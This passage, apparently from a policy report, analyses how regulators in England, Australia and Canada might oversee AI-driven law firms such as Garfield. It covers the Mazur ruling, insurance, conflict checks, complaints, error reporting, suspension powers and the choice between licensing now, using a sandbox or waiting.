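Young responded to *Mazur* by arguing that software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. The second argument is stronger because if the software isn't conducting the litigation, someone else must be. Young can say that he is because he reads and approves the documents, but that would be harder to argue for a claim he had never seen.

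Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, made a similar point in Law Gazette. If the system chooses the next step, writes the claim and files it with only nominal review, the named lawyer may simply be taking the blame for a process she doesn't control. The Court of Appeal did not decide how much review is enough and left the details of supervision to the regulators. Datoo reported that the SRA was reviewing its guidance.

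The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* explains that the reserved work is limited to formal steps in court proceedings. Issuing a claim would therefore count as reserved work, but sending a polite reminder letter is very unlikely to. English firms therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to review claim forms more closely than reminders.

*Mazur* interprets an English statute and concerns delegation to people, so an Australian or Canadian court would not have to follow it. The safest arrangement in either country would be for the responsible lawyer to read and file each claim herself, with the software recording when she did so. At 47 claims a month, this would add little cost.

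### Insurance, conflicts, confidentiality and complaints

Most of these protections already apply to every law firm, but software changes what a regulator should check. The table's second column gives the SRA's position in its 2025 release on Garfield and its 2026 warning notice. The last two columns are inferences from how such a firm works.

| Protection | What the SRA has said | What a regulator could add | Sign of a wrong choice |
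|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Every firm must have a minimum level | The insurer confirms that it covers software errors, including one fault that affects many clients | The insurer disputes a claim, or one fault uses up the cover |
| Conflict checks | The SRA sought reassurance that Garfield had safeguards | The system compares each new client and debtor with all earlier ones | The firm acts for both sides of a debt |
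| Confidentiality | Client data should stay in a secure environment and not train AI models without permission | An outside tester tries to reach other users' data | One client's facts appear in another's letter |
| Complaints | Named solicitors answer for anything that goes wrong | A lawyer replies, using a saved record of the draft, the client's answers and the software version | Nobody can explain how an error got into a document |

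The regulator should think most carefully about insurance, because a faulty deadline rule in the firm's software could harm hundreds of clients, whereas a solicitor who forgets a deadline usually harms one. If a fault ruined 100 claims worth £5,000 each, the clients could lose £500,000. The insurer might treat that as one large loss or 100 small ones, and the policy should make clear which.

Complaints procedures should also be open to debtors, who are not the firm's clients but are harmed if it demands money they do not owe. Because a letter costs £2, it is cheap to pursue weak claims as well as good ones.

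Investors can create another kind of conflict, because they may want the firm to take on claims faster than its lawyers can check them. According to China Newsweek, the SRA examined all of Garfield's investors to make sure they would not push the firm to expand too quickly. Other regulators should do the same, especially in Australia, where non-lawyers can own a law firm.

The person who reports problems to the regulator should also have some independence. Young runs Garfield, reviews its documents and holds both its legal and financial compliance posts. That may be unavoidable in a very small firm, but the person with most to gain from cheaper review then also reports on whether the review works. The SRA has since changed one of its rules to separate compliance roles, which may affect Garfield. A regulator elsewhere could require an outside solicitor to audit the files once or twice a year.

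### Reporting and suspension

By early December 2026, no results of the SRA's monitoring of Garfield had come to light. China Newsweek asked the SRA several times to comment on Taquidir's case and got no useful answer. A regulator elsewhere should decide before the firm opens which figures it wants and which of them it will publish. The most useful would be:

- how many claims ended in full payment, settlement, judgment or nothing
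- how many documents the lawyer read, how long she spent and what she changed
- every error, who found it and whether other files contain the same one
- complaints from clients, debtors and judges
- each important change to the software

Recording who found each error would make the other figures easier to interpret. If the firm's own lawyer finds most of the errors, the review is probably working. If barristers and opponents find them, the files that no outsider has read probably contain more.

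Regulators can't rely on other people to report mistakes. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Senior judges made some of the reports, and some solicitors reported themselves. A small debt claim that the debtor ignores is unlikely to reach a senior judge, so mistakes in it could easily go unreported.

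The SRA may also not protect people on the other side of a case well enough. *MPs* (Rose, 2026) reports that members of Parliament are concerned the SRA is "not equipped" to hold solicitors to account for oppressive litigation. Their concern is about solicitors generally, but debtors who received thousands of automated demands would need the same protection.

Punishing a lawyer is a slow way to deal with faulty software. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a foreign lawyer lost his right to practise in a 2026 disciplinary case after using misleading AI-generated citations in his own defence. Such penalties may deter others, but a regulator also needs to be able to stop a system quickly and make the firm recheck its earlier files.

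The regulator's response should depend on the fault. If the system miscalculates interest, the firm could stop issuing claims that include interest until it has corrected the calculation and found everyone affected. The regulator should stop all new claims if the firm files documents without the required approval, loses its responsible lawyer or insurance, or hides errors. The lawyer, or a stand-in, should continue with existing claims, because clients could miss court deadlines if the whole firm closed suddenly. These grounds are suggestions; the SRA has not published any specifically for AI-driven firms, though it warns that firms ignoring its notice risk disciplinary action.

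Suspending firms too readily would give them a reason to hide small mistakes, and the regulator would receive suspiciously few reports. But if it acted too slowly, a fault the firm already knew about would keep appearing in new claims.

### Licensing now, using a sandbox or waiting

The case for licensing now is strongest when a qualified lawyer owns or directs the firm and reads its documents, because the regulator would be applying familiar rules to a firm that drafts in an unusual way. Delay also harms people who can't get legal help. China Newsweek cites a 2024 survey by the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, in which 38% of people facing a legal problem got no help.

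England's later licences help this case a little. By November 2026, the SRA regulated LawFairy, Conclusive Legal and several other AI-driven firms, so Garfield evidently had not deterred it from licensing more. But LawFairy relies on fixed rules, and Conclusive has a solicitor check everything, so neither is evidence that a firm could safely stop reviewing what an LLM writes. Cox (2026) reported in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* that the mistakes that led to the SRA's warning notice included some at conventional firms such as Pinsent Masons. The notice does not mention Garfield.

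Some praise for the English approach came too early to count as evidence of success. In a commentary for the Law Society of Scotland, San Miguel called Garfield's licence a case study in "regulation done right" only two weeks after the SRA announced it.

A sandbox suits an applicant that the ordinary rules would exclude, such as a Canadian company with outside owners or no lawyer. It lets the regulator limit the number of customers, collect figures and end the experiment if it goes badly. The British government has opened an advisory AI Growth Lab to help innovators understand the rules that apply to them, according to the SRA's *Latest news releases and statements* (2026).

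The main risk is that a sandbox is too small to produce much useful evidence. If a company handled 50 claims in a year without a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be nearly 6%, even if someone had checked every file. The regulator should therefore set a target of several hundred claims, pay for an outside audit and publish the results, which Canada's existing schemes have not done.

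Waiting makes sense if useful evidence is coming soon. The SRA could publish its monitoring results or its revised guidance on supervision, and English judges may adopt new rules on AI-written evidence. But the SRA has not announced a date for any results, and a regulator considering an application could ask the SRA for them privately.

People will also use unregulated services in the meantime. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 4 December 2026) reported that the British government had praised four companies for improving access to justice with AI. Only one of them, LawFairy, was regulated. Another, Contend, helps users prepare legal documents. Refusing to license a firm would not stop people from using services like Contend, which may lack a licensed firm's protections.

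A regulator could therefore license a firm that has a lawyer read every document, use a sandbox to test a company that has no lawyer, and refuse for now to let anyone file LLM-written claims that no person has checked. It should reconsider that refusal if an applicant can produce several hundred independently audited files with very few serious errors and local law allows a lawyer to delegate that much of the work.
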